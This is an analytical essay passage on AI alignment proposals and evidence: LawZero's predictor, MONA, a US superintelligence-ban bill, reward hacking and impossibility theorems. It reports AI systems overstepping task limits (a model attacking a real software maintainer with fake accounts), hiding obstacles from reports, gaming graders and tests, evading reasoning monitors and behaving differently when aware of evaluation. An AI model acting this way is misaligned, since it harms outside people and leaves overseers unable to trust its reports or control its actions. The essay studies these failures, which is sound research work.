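LawZero argues that the predictor could do serious harm only if it were dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers. Nothing in training pushes it to do this, and the training objective penalizes the inaccurate probabilities it would need. For example, predictors are commonly trained with the logarithmic score. If the true risk of an action is 30%, a predictor that estimates 30% receives an average penalty of 0.88 bits, while one that estimates 1% receives 2.0 bits.

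This is better than having a system whose reward rises when people believe something false. But penalizing average error has little effect on situations that training rarely includes, and Cross and colleagues built their catastrophic functions from a single error in one such situation. LawZero answers that one error isn't a coordinated scheme, and its safety case explicitly leaves out one-off honest mistakes.

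That exclusion matters most when the predictor serves as a guardrail. Even if the predictor underestimates the risk of only one action in 10,000, an agent that searches for harmful actions the predictor would allow may find one quickly, like the actor in Turner's story. The guardrail could fail in this way even if it was not trying to deceive anyone.

People can also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which of a thousand actions would most increase a company's profits and then taking the best one. Even if every answer is honest, the combined system pursues profit. LawZero uses separate, auditable code to carry out actions such as searching the web, and a guardrail withholds answers it rates as too risky. The safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse or more capable agents that people build on top of the predictor. LawZero says it is now researching such "agentic extensions",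 so a project that began as an alternative to agents is now looking for a safer way to build them.

The evidence so far is almost entirely theoretical. LawZero describes the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. Its research page, as of November 2026, includes one experiment, on existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could answer easily, often with perfect accuracy. With a few labeled examples, they could also learn to tell two kinds of disturbance apart. Developers have used one of these kinds in training, so a model that detects it might be able to tell that it is being trained. The experiment is a useful warning about tests, but it doesn't measure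 how honest, accurate or free of goals a Scientist AI would be.

### Shortening the horizon

A repair for the same problem keeps the agent and the reinforcement learning but changes how far ahead the reward reaches. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2025 as MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval." Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows:

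r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the immediate reward, r₂ is the next one, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops every term after r₁ and adds an overseer's score for how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer looks ahead, but training does not reward the action for its later results.

In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on passing its own tests. Suppose its programs pass thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones 95% of the time. Ordinary training reinforces writing trivial tests, because they lead to more reward at the next step. Under MONA, the test-writing step gets only the overseer's score. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.3, training reinforces writing thorough tests. The overseer only has to prefer thorough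 tests to trivial ones and doesn't have to discover the cheating strategy.

Farquhar and colleagues used another two-step task to study hidden messages. A language model handled loan applications and could raise its later reward by passing sensitive information to itself in disguised form. In the third setting, an agent on a grid pushed boxes into a hole. The designers wanted only one box in the hole and used a camera to stop the agent after that. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera before pushing in more boxes. In all three settings, ordinary training produced the multi-step cheating and MONA prevented it.

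MONA would also remove the reason for the takeover in the earlier example. The agent gets no credit on day 1 for the rewards that start on day 31, so training strengthens the first move only if the overseer approves of it. An agent could still learn a bad action that pays off at once, or one that merely looks good to the overseer. If developers kept adjusting the overseer's scores to match final results, those scores would again train the agent to pursue long-term results.

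An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if its early steps look useless to the overseer. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that expert commentators at first thought was a mistake, but that helped it win the game. An overseer who shared their opinion and used MONA would have trained AlphaGo not to make that move. The loss in performance is small where people can recognize good steps, but large where the main reason to use AI is that it foresees consequences that they miss. The MONA experiments were small, with only two steps for the language models, so they don't show how large this loss would be in programming or research tasks that take a week.

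### The objection from competition

All these proposals face the objection that people who give up agents will lose to people who use them. Dai raised it against Shah's designs without goals, and it is stronger now that agents are a large part of what AI companies sell. The advantage may also compound if agents speed up AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to using AI in research and development. A company that stopped using agents for research might therefore fall behind in building everything else, including safer systems.

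The objection is stronger against some proposals than others. A tool that waits for approval at every step competes directly with an agent that doesn't, and usually loses on speed. A Scientist AI that serves as a guardrail avoids this competition because it no longer aims to replace agents, and its market grows with the number of agents. LawZero says there is no trade-off between the predictor's accuracy and its safety, which may be true, but customers also care whether the system can do the work they need. With MONA, the performance lost depends on the task. Where ordinary training mostly teaches an agent to write trivial tests, a developer might prefer MONA for commercial reasons.

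Competitive pressure can also be resisted. Bengio and colleagues point out that people have applied the precautionary principle to geoengineering and to research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Far less money was at stake in those cases, and fewer organizations were able to do the work. These cases show that restraint is possible, but they are weak evidence that AI companies would choose it on their own.

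### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

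Under the bill's text, a system counts as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before the text, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive ability and those that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

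Another clause covers much less capable systems. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic," defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six the bill lists, as Reason quotes it, is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

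Reason objects that this outlaws today's systems for what later ones might do. The sponsors said in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. A court might read "automate the process" as meaning the whole process, which would exclude a model that does only part of a researcher's job. But the court would still have to consider "greatly accelerate" and the other traits. Any capable language model would seem to fall under the ban on systems with the capacity to deceive humans. Casar said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and it wouldn't pause simpler systems, but the clause as worded does seem to cover the leading models.

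The bill and the *Science* proposal both respond to the danger of losing control of AI, but they use different criteria for which systems to forbid. Cohen and his coauthors would forbid systems that plan over a long period and are capable enough to be dangerous. The bill's precursor clause lists capabilities and applies whether or not a system has goals.

| System | *Science* proposal | Precursor clause |
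|---|---|---|
| Very capable long-term planner that can automate AI research | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Scientist AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Short-horizon agent that automates AI research | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Weak long-term planner with none of the six traits | Allowed | Allowed |

The second row is a problem for anyone who wants to replace agents, because helping with AI research is one of the main purposes of the Scientist AI. A predictor that surpassed human cognition would also count as superintelligence under the bill, even if it had no goals. But regulators may find it easier to test whether a model can hack into a computer than to establish how far ahead it plans or whether it has a goal. The broader clause would also cover a predictor that someone could turn into an agent with a few lines of code.

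The ban on superintelligence has no exception for a design that somebody shows to be safe. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that people may need a pause, perhaps for years, until they have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. He opposes making the ban permanent or having one country adopt it alone. He thus treats the failure arguments as describing a problem that people might solve. The permanent ban would still apply after they solved it, unless Congress changed the law.

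The objection from competition also arises between countries. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. President Trump had told the UN that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." The bill would have the new department work with the State Department toward international agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on reaching them.

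The bill hasn't become law, and it had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract Republican support. The skinny bill would have to define recursive self-improvement itself, since the larger bill uses the term only once, without defining it. A definition that included any use of AI in AI research would cover much of what the leading companies do today, while one limited to systems that improve themselves without people would let the companies automate nearly everything as long as they kept a few people involved.

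## Reward hacking in language models

Developers stopped writing explicit utility functions because language models were more useful, and no one had to forbid the older design. Since about 2023, people have mostly given AI agents their goals in ordinary sentences. This was an unplanned test of what happens when a field drops the feature that a failure argument is about. If explicit utility functions caused the predicted failures, those failures should have disappeared along with them.

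### Goals written in English

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues for the safety of language agents, which are programs built around a language model. A language agent keeps files of sentences that serve as its beliefs, goals and plans, and repeatedly prompts the model with the relevant ones to choose the next action. In one experiment, language agents lived in a simulated town. One of them, Sam Moore, started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking his neighbors for their votes. By evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

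Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design eases three problems, one of which is reward misspecification. The robot arm that flipped a Lego block was rewarded for height, but designers can simply tell an agent to put the red blocks on the blue ones, and its language model can distinguish flipping a block from stacking it. They make the same point about a boat-racing game in which a program rewarded for hitting targets along the course circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over. An agent told to "Try to win the race" would have no reason to do this.

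In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right but the system learns a different goal that earned just as much in training. Researchers trained agents to open chests with keys in mazes with many chests and few keys. When they moved the agents to mazes with many keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need. In another maze game, the reward was for reaching a piece of cheese that was usually in the upper right corner. The agents learned to go to the corner, even when researchers put the cheese elsewhere in some of the training mazes. People can tell a language agent that keys are only for opening chests.

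The third problem is that nobody can read a neural network's goals from its parameters. But a language agent stores its goals and plans in files, which people or a simpler AI system can check for signs that it is seeking power.

To show how much this might matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from four probabilities by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, all of which assume that people build artificial general intelligence. He gives 0.4 to safe systems being much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones, 0.65 to some systems then meeting inputs that make them seek power, 0.4 to this power-seeking growing until humanity permanently loses control, and 0.95 to that being an existential catastrophe. Their product is about 10%. Dividing the first and third by ten and halving the second reduces it to 0.05%. Cutting the first and third by only half and the second by a quarter gives 1.9%.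 These two results differ by a factor of nearly 40, so the calculation mostly shows how much the estimate depends on one's trust in the design.

They also consider whether the language model inside the agent might have goals of its own, but they think this is unlikely to cause much trouble, because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, it knows nothing about how the agent works, and its parameters don't change while the agent runs. They warn that developers would have a reason to invest in agents trained by reinforcement learning if those performed better.

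Developers now combine the two by using reinforcement learning to train language models on the work that agents do, such as writing software and searching the web. The parameters still usually stay fixed in use, but a current model has often had a lot of practice as an agent, and its instructions commonly describe the tools it controls. The goal in the file is still in English, but how the model pursues it now depends partly on a numerical reward, which was the source of the trouble with the Lego arm.

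### Knowing what people want and wanting it

Even before this change, people disagreed about what language models implied for the older arguments. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) claimed that MIRI's researchers should expect alignment to be easier than they once had. He agreed that they had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand human values. But he thought they had also expected trouble in getting a function that people could consult to learn how good or bad any outcome was. He argued that GPT-4 came close to being such a function, since anyone could ask it about an outcome and usually get a sensible answer. Barnett cited a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares used the flooded cauldron to explain the difficulty of specifying objectives, and said that he himself didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at filling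 a cauldron.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what it prefers. He said the complexity of human values matters because it makes the target for those preferences more detailed and so easier to miss. He granted that language models were a small reason for optimism, because developers might make readable sentences an essential part of how a system thinks, but he considered the opacity of deep learning a much larger reason for pessimism.

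Barnett accepted one commenter's summary of his side of the remaining disagreement. On this view, even if human values are complicated, a programmer can point to them with a very short piece of code that asks GPT whether something is good. Someone on MIRI's side objected that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. Others answered that the person on the phone would be slow and wouldn't know the context, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

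Vojta Kovarik, who shared MIRI's view of the history, offered a version of the argument that evidence could support or weaken. He accepted that current language models care about people's preferences, but doubted that powerful ones would care robustly. By this he meant that they would care about nothing else, that their concern would carry over correctly to new situations, and that it would survive far more optimization pressure.

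Barnett was right that the cauldron story, as Soares told it, was about a badly specified objective, and that a model which understands requests removes much of that difficulty. But this doesn't answer Kovarik, because developers put much less optimization pressure on language models in 2023 than they do now.

### The grader in training

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by researchers at Fudan University, distinguishes three sources of reward for language models. A reward model may predict which answers people would prefer, another AI model may act as judge, or a program may check the result, for example by running tests. Each reduces many considerations to a single score, so very different answers can get the same score. A checker that looks only at the final answer to a math problem gives the same score to a valid proof and a lucky guess with an invented argument.

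The survey sorts the resulting failures into levels by what the model exploits. At the simplest level, the model exploits features that tend to go with good answers, such as length, confident formatting and agreement with the user. At the next level, it takes shortcuts that skip the work, like the invented argument. A model may also exploit a judge's particular biases or hide its errors from the judge. Agents with access to files and tools can go further and rewrite the tests. The Fudan researchers expect exploitation to move up these levels as models become more capable.

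This is much of what we would expect from the argument about proxies. When designers dropped the stored utility function, the proxy moved from the system to the process that trains it. As Turner argued, a trained model need not adopt the proxy as its own goal, but the experiments on OpenAI's o3 described earlier suggest that reinforcement learning can push a model toward doing so.

The survey also reports that cheating spreads, which the older argument didn't clearly predict. Models that learn harmless shortcuts in training can go on to deceive people or hide their intentions in unrelated tasks, sometimes even after safety training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a case from the kind of training Anthropic itself uses. According to the survey, models learn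 to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and then apply that lesson wherever there is an evaluator. The cauldron robot was dangerous only where its utility function left something out, but if the survey's explanation is right, an error in grading programming exercises can affect what a model does in an unrelated conversation.

The Fudan researchers call reward hacking an inevitable result of optimizing under such compression. This is a hypothesis about why many separate findings fit together, and it doesn't predict how far a given reward can be optimized before the results get worse.

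### Measuring over-optimization

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured reward hacking in language models in 2023. Collecting thousands of human judgments is expensive, so they used a fixed reward model, the gold model, instead. They trained a smaller proxy model on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, optimized a language model's answers for the proxy's score, and then scored those answers with the gold model. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback-Leibler divergence K, which is how far the distribution of answers had moved from its starting point. The gold score first rose in proportion to √K, then leveled off or fell while the proxy score kept rising.

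How soon this happens should depend on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for an idealized case in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the developers have M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt, then the average gain in true reward is at most

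σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first term inside the braces limits what optimization can achieve, and the second limits what the data can support. One way to optimize is best-of-N sampling, in which the system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, K is about ln N − (N − 1)/N. If 1% of answers are relevant to each prompt, the formula gives these limits, in standard deviations of true reward:

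| Answers sampled | K | Limit with 600 comparisons | Limit with 300,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

With 600 comparisons, sampling more than about 100 answers gains nothing further. With 300,000 there is still something to gain at 8,192.

Aouad and colleagues then tested how the best achievable result depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection, generated 600 answers to each and had the gold model compare the answers in pairs, producing up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on different amounts of this data and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached with any number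 of samples.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A curve based on log M accounted for 99.0%, which is too close to √(log M) to reliably distinguish the two for that proxy. For the larger proxies, √(log M) was better by a small but statistically significant margin. The general pattern also held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the comparisons. On either curve, each additional comparison adds less than the one before.

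These results bear on the race that Krakovna and colleagues described, in which better learning algorithms keep finding loopholes that worse ones missed. The formula implies that developers who collect ten times as many comparisons can safely sample about ten times as many answers. Specification can therefore keep up with at least this kind of optimization as long as someone keeps paying for data, but the benefit to developers grows very slowly as they spend more.

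The theorem is less informative about disasters. The proxy in its proof gives each answer the average true reward that the comparisons justify, so too much optimization stops helping without doing harm. Real proxies also make errors that cause the decline Gao and colleagues saw. Normally distributed rewards exclude the rare, terrible plans that made a wide search dangerous in the earlier example of trick plans. Both the gold model and the proxy are language models, which may share blind spots that people don't have. The experiments selected from answers that a fixed model had already written, but reinforcement learning changes the model, so it can produce answers the original almost never would. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and full training to future work.

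### The Mythos 5 incident

The best-known failure of 2026 happened while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how good Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was at hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. The testers had turned on internet access, as was standard for them at the time, and turned off the misuse safeguards that come with Anthropic's generally available models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model did things outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no harm resulted.

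In its written reasoning, the model excused its actions on the grounds that the people involved were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by recreating the situation in a simulation and varying it. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make attacks any rarer. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models, though the problems were especially prominent in this one.

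The recreated situations were simulations, so a model that suspected this was right, whatever its reasons. That makes it harder to say what the model would have done if it had been sure the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behavior as important evidence of misalignment. The original incident supports their recommendation, because the same kind of reasoning led to an attack on a real person.

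Calling this incident reward hacking stretches the term, because the model wasn't being trained during the test and had no reward to gain. The flag was the nearest equivalent to a reward, and a model that got it by attacking outsiders would have passed the test in a way the testers didn't intend. But the attack on the maintainer would have been just as bad if it hadn't helped the model get the flag. AISI better describes the incident as a failure to respect the limits of a task.

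Goal misgeneralization is one possible cause. In a training exercise, presumably every machine the model can reach belongs to the exercise, so a model that attacks whatever leads to the flag would earn the same reward as one that attacks only machines in the exercise. The two would behave differently only when someone left internet access enabled. This is a guess about the training, and the published experiments on the model's behavior can't confirm it.

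The incident does support one side of the Barnett dispute, the view that a model's knowledge of people's wishes isn't enough to control what it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected an agent to avoid harmful plans because its language model would recognize them as bad ways to do what people had asked. Anyone who consulted Mythos 5 could learn what it knew about people's wishes, as Barnett had said of GPT-4. It could recognize the harm when asked and often attacked anyway.

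### Three ways of patching a model

Developers have tried to fix such failures at several points, and the results differ.

The most direct way to reduce reward hacking is to improve what training rewards. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra after making changes to training that ranged from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, the new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure became less common, but OpenAI changed several things together, so the result can't show how much the grading contributed.

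The problem may also have shifted to a different behavior. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the next two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this in a section called "Blocker Deception." A partly repaired reward could produce this behavior, since a grader that sees only the final report might well give a higher score to one that mentions no problems, but nobody has shown that this is the cause. Rogero's observation that agents often escalate when developers block one way of cheating is more direct evidence that fixing one behavior can lead to another.

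Another method, inoculation prompting, leaves the flawed reward in place and changes the instructions during training. Suppose a model can pass some programming tests by cheating, and the developers can't find all the tests that allow it. They add a line to the training prompts saying that any way of passing is acceptable. A model that cheats is then doing what it was asked, so training is less likely to turn it into a model that cheats against people's wishes. The developers leave the line out when they release the model. One of the papers that introduced the method gives the result in its subtitle, "Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment." The aim is to stop cheating from spreading to other behavior, though the model still cheats during training.

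The model may simply learn to misbehave under certain conditions. Maxime Riché and a coauthor argued in February 2026 that this confounds results on inoculation prompting, because behavior tied to the training instruction will seem to have disappeared once the instruction is removed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) makes the broader claim that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context. The failure then shrinks in ordinary use but returns when a prompt resembles the training prompts. Evaluators who never test prompts that resemble the trigger will conclude that the remedy worked.

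The simplest patch is to give the model instructions when it is used. OpenAI reports that adding instructions to Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduces how often it fails to mention obstacles. This improvement is limited to Codex because the underlying model is unchanged, and anyone who uses that model without the instructions should expect the original behavior.

A request to report whatever got in the way still covers obstacles that nobody listed, because the model can work out what counts as one. No patch could do this for the cauldron robot, since each penalty covered only the plans its programmers had described. In the discussion of Barnett's post, a MIRI defender asked for concrete ways in which good language understanding would help with alignment. This is one modest example, and the effect of clear instructions in most of the shutdown experiments is another.

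### Which predictions came true

Language models have mostly not failed by taking requests too literally. In the failures that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI describe, the models could understand the request and could often say what was wrong with their own conduct. Models did start exploiting proxies again as soon as developers trained language models hard against a proxy. It is less clear whether goal misgeneralization has returned in a serious form, because the Mythos incident fits it but has other possible explanations.

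The advantage of readable plans is also shrinking. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini counted on being able to see what an agent intended, and a model's written reasoning has helped people catch misbehavior. But the reasons Mythos 5 wrote for its attacks were invalid. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than earlier models, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its successor is better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He notes that monitors that see both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

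Patching has so far worked better than the story of the banned drugs would suggest. In the story, each ban removed only one plan, but changes to training have reduced whole classes of misbehavior at once, including cases that nobody wrote a rule for. This may be partly because language models generalize from corrections, as Armstrong hoped a robot would. The story also assumed a system that finds the best of all available plans. No current model searches nearly that thoroughly, so the story's prediction about such systems remains untested.

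The evidence for how much better patching has worked comes from tests that are becoming less reliable. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment results can show, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and the level of challenge to rise, so he takes similar scores for a new model as a sign that developers are losing ground. A single result is not enough to support that conclusion, but awareness of testing does make results harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's recreated incident, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains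 the improvement. If training explains it, the improvement should hold in ordinary use, but if awareness does, the attacks could return.

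## What impossibility theorems rule out

If tests of AI systems are becoming less reliable, a proof of safety would be more valuable. Several recent papers argue that no such proof is available, or even that no safe system can exist. These papers rely on impossibility theorems, which prove that no system meeting certain assumptions can have every property in a desired set. For decades, computer scientists have responded to such theorems either by abandoning a line of research or by changing an assumption and continuing.

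### Neural networks with one layer

The perceptron is an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what perceptrons can compute.

The standard illustration is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron with weights w₁ and w₂ would have to meet four conditions:

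- Inputs 0 and 0 give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training can't find any that do.

Adding a hidden layer of units between the inputs and the output removes the limit. For example, hidden unit A can output 1 if the inputs add up to more than 0.5, and hidden unit B can output 1 if they add up to more than 1.5. The network then outputs 1 if A − B is more than 0.5.

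| Inputs | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The book's theorems go well beyond XOR and cover machines with an intermediate layer whose units each see only a few inputs. For example, a machine with an intermediate layer can tell whether the number of active inputs is odd only if at least one unit is connected to every input. Liu's *reading perceptron book* describes the mathematical part as a theory of two-layered perceptrons with no empirical results.

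The theorems are still true, but the pessimism about larger networks was never proved. Researchers had known since the 1940s that networks with enough layers can compute any logical function, but they lacked a good way to train the hidden layers. Minsky and Papert guessed that extending perceptrons by adding layers would be "sterile." In 1986 David Rumelhart and his colleagues reported that they had overcome the training problem. Two years later, Minsky and Papert predicted that networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce errors, would fail to scale up, but today's language models are trained this way.

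Neural networks were already competing for money and computing power with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and symbols, when the book appeared. Histories of AI often blame the book for the decline of neural-network research in the 1970s, but some historians argue that people came to read its proofs as the end of neural networks because symbolic AI had gained the funding and the authority. In Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert writes that people took the book to prove the approach was dead, when it had "really demonstrated something much less than this."

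### Agreement between computers

Suppose several computers each start with a vote, 0 or 1, and must all settle on the same value. If they all start with the same vote, they must choose it. Messages always arrive eventually but can take any amount of time, so a computer that hears nothing from another can't tell whether the other has crashed or is just slow. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if even one computer may crash, no deterministic protocol (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee a decision.

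The first half of the proof finds a starting point from which either result is possible. With three computers, the votes 000 must lead to 0 and the votes 111 to 1. Changing one vote at a time gives the sequence 000, 100, 110, 111. If each starting point allowed only one result, the result would have to switch somewhere, say between 100 and 110. These differ only in the second computer's vote. If that computer crashes before sending anything, the other two have the same information in both cases and must reach the same result in both. So at least one of the two starting points allows either result. The second half shows that an unlucky order of messages can always lead from one undecided state to another, so the computers may never decide.

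Researchers responded by changing the assumptions. In randomized protocols, computers that can't settle a vote flip coins and try again. If three computers reach a decision whenever their coins all match, which happens a quarter of the time, the chance that they are still undecided after 20 rounds is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Other protocols, such as Paxos and Raft, never let two computers choose different values but guarantee a decision only once messages arrive promptly enough. Many databases and cloud services rely on them.

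The theorem was useful because it listed assumptions that designers could change one at a time. Thornley and Nayebi used their shutdown theorems in the same way. Thornley gave up the assumption of complete preferences, and Nayebi gave up the assumption of a single reward. Eckersley took the same approach when he left some comparisons undecided.

### Hiding how a program works

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code is hard to understand. Under the strongest definition, the rewritten code must reveal nothing beyond what running the program reveals. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator achieves this for every program.

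Their idea uses two secret strings, α and β, each 128 bits long. Program C returns β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Someone who can only run C and D will almost certainly see only zeros, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values of α. But someone who has C's code can give it to D and get 1. If C always returned 0, they would get 0. Obfuscating C doesn't help, since the obfuscated version must still return β when its input is α.

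The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size do the same thing on every input, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. This doesn't promise to hide any particular secret, but after other researchers proposed a first candidate in 2013, cryptographers showed that it could be used to build many other tools, including public-key encryption. Attacks broke many early candidates. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction based on assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years. It is far too slow for ordinary software, and a large quantum computer would break one of its assumptions, but it showed that the weaker goal is very probably achievable.

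### Checking all programs and checking one

Rice's theorem (1953) is the impossibility result closest to AI alignment. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines a universal alignment verifier as a procedure that decides, for every program, whether its behavior counts as aligned. Rice's theorem implies that no such verifier exists, as long as some possible behavior counts as aligned and some doesn't.

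The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Given any program M, we can build a new program that runs M and then, if M stops, does something unsafe. If doing nothing forever counts as safe, the new program is safe exactly when M never stops, so a universal verifier could decide whether any program stops. If doing nothing forever counts as unsafe, the same construction works with a safe action at the end.

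The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. A program that ignores its input and prints "no" is easy to verify. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. They designed the kernel with the proof in mind. A verifier can also avoid the theorem by returning "can't tell" for some programs, and developers can then use only the programs it approves.

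Large language models are still hard to verify. Nobody has an exact specification of aligned behavior, and training produces billions of parameters that aren't arranged to make proofs easier. Neither difficulty comes from Rice's theorem, and the theorem doesn't show that either is permanent.

### What to ask about a theorem

These cases suggest several questions about any impossibility theorem:

- Does it cover all systems or only some? Every single-layer perceptron fails at XOR, while Rice's theorem says only that any proposed verifier fails on some programs.
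- Is it about the worst case or the typical one? Computers may never agree if messages arrive in an unlucky order, but such an order may be very rare.
- Does it exclude an approximate solution as well as an exact one? Barak and his colleagues ruled out the strongest kind of obfuscation while leaving a useful weaker kind.
- Does the failure appear only in the limit, or at a capability that people might build? Cross and colleagues define a catastrophic value function by what happens as optimization grows without bound, though in their railway example a crash was already likely at a modest level.
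- Is the failure possible or likely? The same theorems prove that a bad value function could pass a test, but not that training tends to produce one.

Some recent papers claim to rule out nearly every approach to AI safety, and their arguments often depend on a hasty answer to one of these questions.

### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that safe policies are infinitely rare, too hard to check, impossible to learn from available data, too complex to store, and undermined by training for capability. Yao starts from the "Enumeration Paradox": developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules a system should follow, yet safe training would supposedly need examples that cover all those rules, which would require the list. But the same reasoning would make it impossible to learn to recognize cats. Learning works by generalizing from incomplete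 examples, so what matters is how well it generalizes.

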